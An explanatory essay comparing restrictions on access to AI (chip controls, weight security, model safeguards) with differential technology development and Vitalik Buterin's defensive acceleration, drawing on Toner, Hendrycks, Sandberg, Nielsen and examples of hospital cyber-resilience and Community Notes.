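# Defensive acceleration and differential technology development as alternatives to restricting access to AI

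## What is denial, and what do its alternatives propose?

Differential technology development and defensive acceleration are related proposals for limiting the harm that people could do with advanced artificial intelligence. Both call for developing protections, such as vaccines, air cleaning, early detection of new pathogens, and software with fewer exploitable flaws, so that society can cope once dangerous AI capabilities are widely available. Differential technology development means getting protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they offset. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a program from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, for speeding up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power.

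Defensive acceleration and differential technology development compete with denial, the policy of preventing actors from obtaining dangerous AI capabilities by controlling chips, the files that make up an AI model, or the uses that a developer permits. Supporters of denial usually call it nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The misuse argument

The case for denial starts from misuse, meaning deliberate harm by people who get hold of a capable system. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, reconstructs it in five steps. Toner, a researcher on AI policy, disagrees with where it ends up, but she states it fairly:

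1. AI is advancing quickly, including at programming and at scientific research.
2. At some point those skills could make it much easier to carry out an attack that does massive harm, for instance by hacking critical infrastructure or releasing a new bioweapon.
3. The world contains enough people who want to do this that some of them will try.
4. Present defenses would not reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions.
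5. Therefore the only way to manage the risk is to keep such systems from spreading.

Step 2 is a claim about skill. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) illustrate it with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult was willing to carry out such an attack but had limited expertise. The worry is that an AI model could give the next such group the expertise it lacks. The case shows that such groups can exist, but one cult is weak evidence of how many would try.

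Toner finds steps 1 to 4 "basically right". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists and well-known skeptics of AI catastrophe, partly agree. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that the risk of bioweapons is real but object to calling it an AI risk, since information about such weapons is already online. They expect that whatever stops existing bioterrorists, such as limits on dangerous materials and equipment, will also stop those who use AI.

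Step 4 describes only current defenses, so step 5 follows from it only if defenses cannot improve enough, or cannot improve fast enough. That assumption is what the two sides disagree about.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups each make a serious attempt at an attack, and each has a 5 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^20, or about 64 percent. Halving either the number of attempts or the success rate lowers it to about 40 percent. Roughly speaking, denial reduces the number of capable attempts, while better defenses reduce the success rate (and the damage from an attack that gets through, which the formula leaves out). To bring the overall chance down to 5 percent, denial alone would have to stop 19 of the 20 groups, or defenses alone would have to cut the success rate to about a quarter of one percent. Both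 would be hard to achieve, which is one reason to be wary of relying on a single approach.

### The three pillars of denial

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose a separate deterrence scheme for rivalry between great powers. The nonproliferation part of their strategy is aimed at what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and has three pillars.

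Compute security restricts access to AI chips, the specialized processors that developers need to train and run large models. A seller of high-end chips would apply for a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer. Inspectors would visit data centers to check that the chips are still there, and would verify that obsolete ones are scrapped. The proposal also includes firmware, the code closest to the hardware, that would use signal delays to estimate a chip's location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, and disable the chip if it has entered an unauthorized country. Chips are a natural place to start because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike copies of an algorithm.

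Information security restricts access to research ideas and to model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose stricter vetting of staff, access for only those employees who need it, and government help with intelligence on hackers. They want to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak weights on principle. They do not expect to stop a superpower's spies, and they think that trying would make American companies lose much of their foreign talent. They also propose an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. This agreement would restrict developers who choose to release a model openly, and it is the most contentious item in the package.

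AI safeguards, which Hendrycks and colleagues call AI security, restrict what users can get from a company's model. Developers train the model to refuse requests that would help terrorists, filter its inputs and outputs, and add mechanisms that interrupt it when its internal processing relates to weapons. Identity checks allow exceptions, so a virologist with a legitimate need can get answers that an anonymous user can't. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around such safeguards before one succeeded. This is a real achievement, though it also shows that the safeguards can be beaten.

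Narayanan and Kapoor think safeguards have a more basic limit than any such count can show. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model has no information to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a scammer's, because the harmful part of the plan is in the attacker's own software. They conclude that the main defenses should act later in the attack, through email filters, browser warnings and operating systems that block unauthorized access. Arguably, a request for help with a dangerous pathogen is easier to recognize as harmful than a request for a polite email, so their objection is strongest where each step of an attack looks innocent.

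Access is hardest to restrict for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer guard them, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards. Release is also irreversible, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a motivated user can still find a copy. The same review says that open weights let researchers outside the big companies test models for flaws and adapt them to neglected languages, and let organizations with sensitive records run models on their own machines without sending data to anybody. A ban would give up some of these benefits.

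### Resilience and the terms around it

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to many actors. It can happen through published weights, theft, or other developers learning to build something equally good. Denial is the attempt to prevent or slow diffusion. Toner rejects step 5 because the cost of matching any given level of capability keeps falling, so restrictions would have to reach more and more people while achieving less. She would rather use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare defenses.

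Together, those defenses make up a society's resilience, which is its ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm when attackers have a given level of AI capability. Resilience differs from denial because its definition holds the attackers' tools fixed. A well-prepared city is more resilient than a less prepared neighbor even if the same criminals, with the same software, threaten both.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) shows where each approach applies along a chain that runs from the development of a capability to its diffusion, a harmful use, an initial harm, and the wider impact. Measures at the first two links change which capabilities exist and who has them. Without changing either, measures at the later links make the harmful use harder or riskier, stop it from causing the initial harm, or limit what follows. The paper calls these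 later measures adaptation and uses resilience to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting, though many other writers use resilience for the whole effort. It compares the split to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate. By an OECD estimate cited in the paper, preparation gets 27 percent of climate finance.

The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. If a week of an attacker's work takes a year of defenders' work to block, the balance favors offense. Hendrycks and colleagues base a rule on this balance. Technology that favors defense should spread widely, technology that favors offense and could cause a catastrophe should not, and technology that favors offense but does only local harm is open to debate. Their opponents could accept that rule almost as written but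 would dispute which category AI belongs in.

### One hospital network, two approaches

Suppose a hospital network relies on an aging program with a security flaw that nobody has found, including the program's vendor and the hospitals' technicians. A man with modest technical skill wants to shut the hospitals down. He could not find the flaw himself, but a capable enough AI model could find it for him.

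Suppose an attacker wants to use an AI model to find a flaw in a program that hospitals run. Denial means keeping him from using such a model. Chip controls are meant to keep him from assembling the hardware to build or run one, and information security is meant to keep him from getting a copy of the weights. If he goes to an AI company instead, an identity check turns him away or safeguards block his request. When all of this works, there is no attack, and the hospitals have not had to do anything. But the flaw is still in the program, so the hospitals are as exposed as before to the next person who discovers it, by hand or with a model from another source.

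Resilience involves fixing the flaw, containing the intrusion and recovering from the damage. The software company, perhaps using an equally capable model, searches its own code, finds the flaw and issues a repair, which the hospitals then have to install. If they install it too late, monitoring can still detect an intruder. Segmentation, which divides a network into compartments, can keep an intruder who got in through the billing office away from the intensive care unit. If the man does bring systems down, technicians rebuild them from offline backups he couldn't reach, while staff keep working using procedures they have practiced. These defenses don't depend on how he found the flaw or whether he used AI.

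Cyberattacks on hospitals are common and already disrupt patient care. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances, tell people to stay away from its main hospital in Albuquerque and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). The US Health Management Academy counted more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, or over one a month, according to The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026).

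Detection can make a large difference in such cases. In the autumn of 2026, attackers broke into a cold-storage vendor of France's national blood service and raised the temperature thresholds to dangerous levels. Despite the breach, the service noticed in time to rescue its blood samples, according to NPR's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026). The National reports that weeks earlier, hackers had attacked more than 700 French supermarkets in a similar way, raising temperatures to destroy tonnes of food. The two incidents are not a controlled comparison, and a blood bank presumably watches its refrigerators more closely than a grocer does.

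Preparations for recovery also help when there is no attacker. In November 2026 an internal fault at Microsoft left hundreds of British hospitals and doctors' surgeries unable to confirm appointments or see patient information. Denial can't help with such a fault, but backup systems and practiced routines can. Ras Al Khaimah Hospital in the United Arab Emirates told The National that it has redundant systems, regular backups, a segmented network, automatic generators and periodic drills. The hospital was describing its own readiness, not how it performed in an attack, but its list illustrates how ordinary most of the measures are.

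Resilience relies on ordinary measures, but every hospital, school and power company has to carry them out. Denial places demands on a fairly small number of chip sellers and AI developers, and on the governments that supervise them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favor resilience, concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that hospitals are among the systems that currently lack the capacity to defend themselves, and that the American government's record on resilience has been underwhelming. Bengio and colleagues rate incident response as relatively mature but find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI setting.

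### What the choice depends on

Most participants want some of both, but they disagree about which approach to rely on more and for how long. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and value it partly for the time it gives policymakers to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous capability. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that policymakers should reject nonproliferation, though Kapoor and Narayanan allow in their later essay that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. For open-weight models, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that preparation should "reinforce, not replace" governance of the technology itself.

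Whether these alternatives work depends first on whether defense can match offense. Hendrycks and colleagues think it often cannot in the two areas that matter most, biology and cybersecurity, because a cure takes much longer to develop than an engineered pathogen takes to spread, and a defender has to repair every software flaw while an attacker needs only one that was overlooked. If they are right, a hospital could take every sensible precaution and still fail to protect itself.

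It also depends on whether defenders can install the protections in time. A repair doesn't protect the hospital's machines until it is installed, and an outbreak may begin while the vaccine is still in development. Toner writes that "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil.

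## How is differential technology development supposed to lower risk?

Differential technology development is meant to lower risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive. If a broadly protective vaccine arrives before the tools for engineering a new virus become common, there is never a period when many people could make the virus and nobody could stop it. The order may also be easier to change than which technologies eventually exist. A government that can't prevent a technology forever may still be able to get a defense against it a few years sooner by funding its development.

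### Bostrom's principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thinks somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, and that no ban will be completely effective in a world of many independent governments. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough. For example, a few factories that violate a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals do limited damage. But a single violation could be fatal if the banned item is a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild, a danger many people worried about at the time.

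Bostrom argues that people have some power over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposes slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies." For biotechnology, he lists vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics.

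Bostrom did not offer differential technology development as a replacement for restricting access. In the same paper, he imagines that self-copying machines turn out to be much easier to build than any defense against them. Governments would then have to stop the underlying technology from spreading, by force if persuasion failed, until countermeasures were in place.

Bostrom returned to the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used it to explore how the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies would affect the risks, according to Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg in *Differential Technology Development*.

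### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

With Sandberg as a co-author, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea to people who fund and regulate research. Most earlier work on responsible innovation had tried to shape one technology at a time. Sandbrink and colleagues want governments to look at a whole portfolio, because one technology can change how dangerous another is. *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, their summary of the paper, defines four classes:

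- Risk-increasing technologies do insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology so that it does less harm.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk without modifying the risky technology.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk.

Fossil fuels illustrate all four. A coal plant increases risk. Carbon capture is a safety technology because it changes what the plant emits, and solar panels are a substitute for the plant. A sea wall would count as defensive because it protects a town without changing the plant. Such defenses can also push harm onto other people. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, points out that flood barriers can worsen erosion on neighboring land.

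One of Sandberg's examples of safety technology is the permissive action link, a code lock that the United States began adding to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The military resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and by one account the codes may have been set to all zeros on purpose. Sandberg concludes that a safety feature often does little if engineers add it late, so the order of development matters within a single project too.

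Low-emission energy is the main precedent for this approach. Governments and companies backed solar power as a substitute for fossil fuels before it was competitive. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89 percent. Lower prices increase sales, which reduces prices further.

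Solar power is an encouraging precedent but not a close match for protection against AI misuse. The owner of a solar panel can sell the electricity it produces, while a pathogen sensor earns its owner nothing in a year without an outbreak. Private demand is therefore less likely to start the cycle of rising sales and falling prices that helped solar power. Climate damage also builds up over decades, which gave solar power time to improve.

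### When can people change the order?

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable". Their claims became more modest as they revised the paper. The original version of *Differential technology development* called the approach a principle and said it could still help late in a harmful technology's spread. A revision described it as one way to find policy options, which then need broader assessment. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the original name.

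Delay is the hardest part. *Thinking Out Loud* quotes a warning from Sandbrink and colleagues that delay may be difficult unless a single actor, or a few coordinating ones, leads the technology. Sandberg reaches a similar view from history, finding that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Nuclear weapons meet the first condition because a state must obtain and refine rare materials. Human reproductive cloning meets the second. US export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy and send abroad. AI falls somewhere between these cases because training a frontier model takes conspicuous data centers, but the finished weights are a file that is easy to copy.

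A technology is easier to speed up when the work is neglected and builds on an existing technical core. Sandberg thinks an unglamorous field is often a good sign. Early research in a new area tends to produce large gains, while later work takes more and more effort to find anything new, so a modest grant achieves the most early on. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program show that money can bring a technology forward by a decade or more, but he considers them poor models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

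Substitution depends on whether the safer option does the same job. Some scientists have proposed vaccinating wild animals with a transmissible virus that would carry the vaccine from one animal to the next. Sandberg sees obvious biosecurity risks in this and suggests delivering the vaccine without a virus. If the safer method protects the animals as cheaply, nobody has to give up the benefit, and people have less reason to evade a restriction on the risky method.

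*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) explains why markets wouldn't supply this protection on their own. Markets make products safer through what Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, calls the safety loop. His example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After several Comets crashed, the aircraft never really recovered commercially, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. The loop works when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk, but it works badly when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades or is hard to measure. It would work badly for catastrophic misuse of AI, because most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be customers of the company whose model had helped to cause it.

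### What a shorter window is worth

A simple model shows how much changing the order in which technologies arrive could reduce risk. Suppose that a dangerous technology carries a hazard of h a year, so that the chance of catastrophe in any short period is h multiplied by the period's length. A defense arrives w years later and removes the hazard. The chance of avoiding catastrophe until then is exp(−hw), so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−hw).

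The table uses an invented hazard of 0.05 a year. In the last column, the defense removes only 90 percent of the hazard, and society then faces the rest for 20 years.

| Years until the defense arrives | Chance of catastrophe before it arrives | Chance including the next 20 years, with a 90 percent defense |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 26% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 0 | 0% | 9.5% |

Shortening the window from four years to two almost halves the chance of a catastrophe during it, and shortening it to one year almost halves that chance again. A funder who can't get the defense built in time to prevent the window therefore still lowers the chance by more than four percentage points for each year saved.

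Only the product of h and w matters in this formula, so halving the hazard lowers the risk as much as halving the wait. Denial can reduce the hazard, and faster work on defenses can shorten the wait. Halving both cuts the risk in the four-year case from 18 percent to about 5 percent. Delay shortens the wait only if it postpones the threat by more than it postpones the defense. A pause that moves both dates back by five years leaves w unchanged. It might still be useful for other reasons, including the last two listed in the title of *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*.

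The 90 percent defense leaves a hazard of 0.005 a year, which adds up to a 9.5 percent risk over 20 years, the same as two years with no defense. Even a defense that arrives on time therefore needs to be highly effective. If the defense arrives after one year, the total risk is 14 percent. Eliminating that one-year delay would lower the total to 9.5 percent, whereas keeping the delay and improving the defense from 90 to 99 percent would lower it to about 6 percent.

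A constant hazard is probably unrealistic, since more people can misuse a technology as it spreads. If the hazard rises from 0.02 in the first year to 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the four-year risk is still 18 percent, but a defense that arrives after two years cuts it to about 6 percent, compared with 9.5 percent under a constant hazard. In that case, an early defense is worth more than the table suggests. But attackers may learn to get around a defense, and the remaining hazard would then grow with time.

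### Objections and replies

This approach assumes that people can tell a protective technology from a dangerous one. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber. A research funder could easily make a similar mistake.

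Nielsen adds that people often disagree about whether a technology is protective even when they understand it. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looks purely defensive, would have made the United States less afraid of retaliation and so more likely to strike first. Conversely, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens devastation in order to prevent war. Nielsen finds similar disputes over brain-computer interfaces, which might strengthen human thinking or let companies influence it, and over geoengineering, which might limit climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even a vaccine can serve an aggressor who denies it to the other side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance.

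Bostrom's own list also includes technologies that could increase risk. In 2002 he listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a technology to accelerate because it could bring defenses against nanotechnology sooner. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call this differential technology development, and he points out that superintelligence would increase risk if it helped attackers more than defenders. Bostrom also favored surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default.

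Sandberg replies that prediction is unreliable but sometimes possible. It is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when progress is incremental, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. For example, physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be more destructive than a conventional one. Nielsen agrees that many current technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials, are easy to classify, and recommends repeated, independent evaluation for the others. His examples cast doubt mainly on predictions about broad, powerful technologies and those that upset a balance of threats between states, and much less on predictions about something like a filter that removes viruses from a school's air.

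Another objection is that most research is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both protection and attack. Bostrom called developments that help both sides equally "neutral" for security. In the window model, a grant that brings the threat and the defense forward by the same amount achieves nothing. The best response is to fund work tied closely to a specific protection. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption that can withstand a quantum computer, a machine that could break nearly all of today's encryption once fully developed. Engineers can install the new encryption before such machines exist, and designing it does little to help anybody build one. In basic biology research, defensive work is rarely so easy to separate from work that helps attackers.

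Another argument is that somebody will build the dangerous technology anyway. Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, a general version of this argument, is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture doesn't specify the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

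He also points out that protective research is robust for the same reason that bans are fragile. Suppose that 20 laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of mistakenly deciding to build something dangerous. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 88 percent. If 20 funders each have a 10 percent chance of recognizing a useful defense, and they also decide independently, the chance that at least one pays for it is the same. That funder may not have enough money to finish the job, but it doesn't need the other 19 to agree.

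Restrictions can still be useful. Nielsen compares a ban to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are worth having. He notes that public opposition raised the cost of some nuclear technologies so much that companies may never have developed them. Whether "somebody will do it" depends on the technology and also on the rivalry between states. In the strategic model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not deploy a risky technology before it catches up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

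The most awkward objection is that speeding up a defense can also speed up the threat. If a project brings the defense forward by two years and the threat forward by one, the window between them shrinks by only one year. If it brings the threat forward by three, the window grows by a year. Nielsen has argued that some work on making AI safe has plausibly accelerated AI itself. This objection has no general answer, so a funder has to estimate both effects for each project.

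### Speeding up protective uses of AI

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied Bostrom's principle to AI under the name differential intellectual progress. They wanted progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI capability, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt extend the principle to how people use AI. They expect general progress in AI to make many protective applications possible, and they want those applications to appear as soon as models can support them.

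Some of the tools that proponents favor would keep people better informed. AI forecasters could warn of new dangers, and automated fact-checkers could help the public judge which claims to trust. Other tools would help rivals reach agreements, for instance by searching for a deal that suits every party or by checking compliance with a treaty without leaking military secrets. The remaining tools address particular dangers and include AI systems that do safety research, screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks, or protect computers from intruders. Better computer security could also keep thieves from stealing a powerful model, so differential technology development can speed up tools for denying access too.

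Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose four ways to make an application available sooner. One example of such an application would be a system that spots an unfamiliar pathogen in genetic data.

1. Developers could collect suitable training data and build a test that scores a model's performance, since a good test gives them something to train against.
2. They could improve an existing model with further training or with scaffolding, which is software around the model that helps it carry out a task.
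3. AI companies and governments could reserve computing power for the project. This would matter more as AI systems took over more of the research.
4. Somebody could remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, by designing a usable interface and making sure that health agencies are ready to adopt the system.

The gain might be only a few weeks or months for a product that companies already want to sell, but many months or even years for a neglected application. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that small gains can matter when AI is improving quickly, because a few months could decide whether the protective capability or the dangerous one comes first. The window model only partly supports this. With a hazard of 0.05 a year, gaining three months lowers the risk by about one percentage point. The reduction is larger if the hazard is high or rising fast.

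Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses several ways the plan could fail. Companies might have built the same tool anyway, or a new generation of models might make the work obsolete. The paper answers that a short-lived lead is still valuable if it comes at a crucial time, and that a good dataset is likely to stay useful for longer than scaffolding built for one model. The plan could also be dangerous if it accelerated AI in general. The paper suggests that a negotiation tool would have very little effect of this kind, whereas automated research in one field could spill over into others. It treats such acceleration as a drawback to be weighed against the benefit of having the tool earlier.

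Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that slowing down risky AI should be part of the response, but they consider it less promising than building useful tools. Delay often needs a consensus and antagonizes people who want the technology, while anyone can start building a tool. They suggest that around 30 percent of people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools, which is a large share for a plan based on plausible reasoning rather than measured gains. They also warn that some coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power, a danger central to Buterin's version of the idea.

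## What does defensive acceleration (d/acc) add to the idea?

Defensive acceleration adds to differential technology development the political condition that a protection should make attacks harder without giving more power to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin set this out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to the "techno-optimist manifesto" that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Andreessen argued that markets and technology would lead to a much brighter future, and attacked people who fear progress and want to keep the world as it is.

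Buterin agrees with much of this. Life expectancy rose so far over the past century that the gains outweigh even the two world wars, and he thinks delaying progress by ten years would be very harmful. But he doesn't believe people pursuing profit will choose the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar power also needed deliberate support.

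Buterin worries about AI for two reasons. It might escape human control and kill everyone, which he gave a probability of 8 or 9 percent in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. It might also let a handful of people rule a country permanently, since a dictator with automated surveillance and robot soldiers would no longer need human soldiers to cooperate. Buterin thinks that putting advanced AI in the hands of one international body, a common proposal for preventing loss of control, would make permanent dictatorship more likely.

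Buterin also thinks a monopoly on advanced AI would be unpopular. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather have one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. A majority chose the delay every time. But Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so their distrust of central control is unsurprising.

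The "d" in d/acc can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. "Differential" refers to Bostrom's principle of differential technology development, which effective altruists had already adopted. Buterin tells them that d/acc is a re-branding of that principle with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

### Why easy defense might help free societies

Buterin claims that free societies do better where defense is easy. His main example is Switzerland, which gives its cantons substantial power, decides major questions by referendum, and has mountains that make it hard to invade. He adds the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, and contrasts both with the Eurasian steppe, where riders could attack from any direction. He argues that when attack is easy, people either fight until the strongest rules or accept a protector who never gives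 up power.

He also argues that groups govern themselves badly when they have to punish someone. He once advised Gitcoin Grants, which uses small donations to decide how to divide a larger pot of money. When some of the money went to divisive Twitter personalities, he proposed letting people pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated the idea. Defensive technology can make some punishment unnecessary. For example, if computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers.

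The historical evidence for the political claim is thin. Buterin picked his cases to illustrate it, and others count against it: mountainous Afghanistan has not become a liberal democracy, while the flat Netherlands has. Castles were also defensive, and they helped feudal lords dominate the people around them. Buterin acknowledges this in his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), writing that he wants defense like Switzerland's, not like that of medieval lords. Easy defense may protect a free society from its neighbors, but it can protect a tyrant just as well, so it matters who owns the defense.

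### Physical, biological and cyber defense

Buterin divides defensive technology into four fields. Two deal with the physical world, one at large scale (infrastructure and conventional defense) and one at microscopic scale (biology). The other two deal with information. Cyber defense covers attacks where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, such as hacking someone's account, and information defense covers cases where they often can't, such as misleading political claims.

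For large-scale physical defense, Buterin puts resilient infrastructure ahead of missile shields. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from supply chain collapse rather than blast and radiation. One of his examples is the satellite internet service Starlink, which kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion while relying little on local cables and towers. He wants similar systems for electricity, food and vaccines, so that a village could keep going if its suppliers disappeared.

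Suppose that one power station supplies 10,000 homes and an attacker can destroy ten targets. Hitting the station blacks out every home. If each home has its own solar panels and battery, ten strikes black out only ten homes. The panels are also of little use for attacking anyone, which is the main reason Buterin considers such technology safe to accelerate. The advantage disappears if all 10,000 systems run the same flawed software, because one intrusion could disable them all. Starlink has a related weakness because, although it reduces dependence on local equipment, a single company, SpaceX, operates it. It therefore satisfies the "defense" part of d/acc better than the "decentralization" part.

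Buterin is warier of weapons, even those that seem to help a defender. He notes that Ukraine, with hardly any navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But an engineer who builds a weapon for one war can't control who uses it in the next. He thinks enthusiasm for military technology relies on the belief that the dominant power will usually be on the right side.

Cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light is an example from biology. It works on airborne viruses that nobody has identified yet, and it doesn't require anyone to obey an order. Buterin suggests that good filtration could clear a typical virus particle from a room in about a minute instead of an hour.

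In cyber defense, Buterin emphasizes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. A website visitor could prove that she is a citizen of a particular country without revealing who she is. If she tried to register twice, the method would produce the same code both times, so the site could block fake accounts without anyone keeping a list of the real users. Buterin worries that an attacker could get around this by buying real identities from people in poor villages for perhaps $35 each. At that price, 10,000 identities would cost $350,000, a small sum for a hostile government.

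### Information defense and Community Notes

Information defense is difficult because someone has to decide what is true. Buterin notes that Bitcoin's most devoted supporters call his currency, Ethereum, a scam, so a filter that relied on their judgment would block him. He wants tools that don't assume a trusted authority, and his favorite is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Users write short notes that correct a post or add context, other users rate the notes, and X displays those that win support from people who usually disagree.

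The algorithm estimates two numbers for each note, which Buterin calls helpfulness and polarity, and two for each user, friendliness and polarity. Polarity measures where a note or user falls on the main political divide. In simplified form:

predicted rating = user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. The multiplied term accounts for ratings that come from political agreement, so helpfulness measures a note's appeal to everyone. The table shows invented values for two notes, with users who have a friendliness of zero and a polarity of 1 or −1.

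| | Partisan note | Neutral correction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Polarity | 1 | 0 |
| Rating from users with polarity 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Rating from users with polarity −1 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average if 90 percent of raters have polarity 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A simple average would rank the partisan note first because its supporters outnumber its opponents. Ranking by helpfulness puts the neutral correction well ahead. This suggests that the method favors defense, because a faction can't get its note displayed just by turning out more voters.

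When Buterin reviewed actual notes, those with extreme polarity were fiercely partisan, while the most helpful ones tended to be plain corrections. One identified a picture of a drone show as AI-generated. Another corrected the novelist Stephen King, who had given a monthly figure for COVID deaths as a daily one. That correction suited one political side but still won broad support. Buterin's review helps check whether the algorithm works as its designers intended, but it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

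Users have complained that notes appear too slowly and can be manipulated. During the war in Gaza, some notes appeared a day after a false claim had spread, when most readers had already formed an opinion. Other users suspected that organized pro-Russian accounts were voting down notes about Ukraine. X has since made notes appear faster, and Buterin suggests giving more weight to users whose early votes match the later consensus. He also recommends prediction markets, where people bet on future events and can profit from being right early, although few people bet on obscure questions.

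To limit manipulation, he wants designers to prove how much damage an attacker with a given number of accounts could do. He has proved that in one method of dividing charitable funds, an attacker who controls k accounts can extract at most an amount proportional to k², so doubling the number of accounts could quadruple the theft but not empty the whole pot. Community Notes has no such limit on the damage from an attacker who builds up accounts on both sides of the political divide. X also runs the system and could change or remove it. Because the algorithm is public, outsiders can more easily notice a change, but they can't prevent one.

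### What goes wrong when one element is missing?

In *d/acc*, Buterin explains why he thinks the program needs all three of its elements by describing what happens without each.

- **Without "defensive":** Developers spread powerful technology widely but don't ask whether it helps attackers. This may prevent one group from seizing control at the outset. But if attack is easy, society faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then rules permanently.
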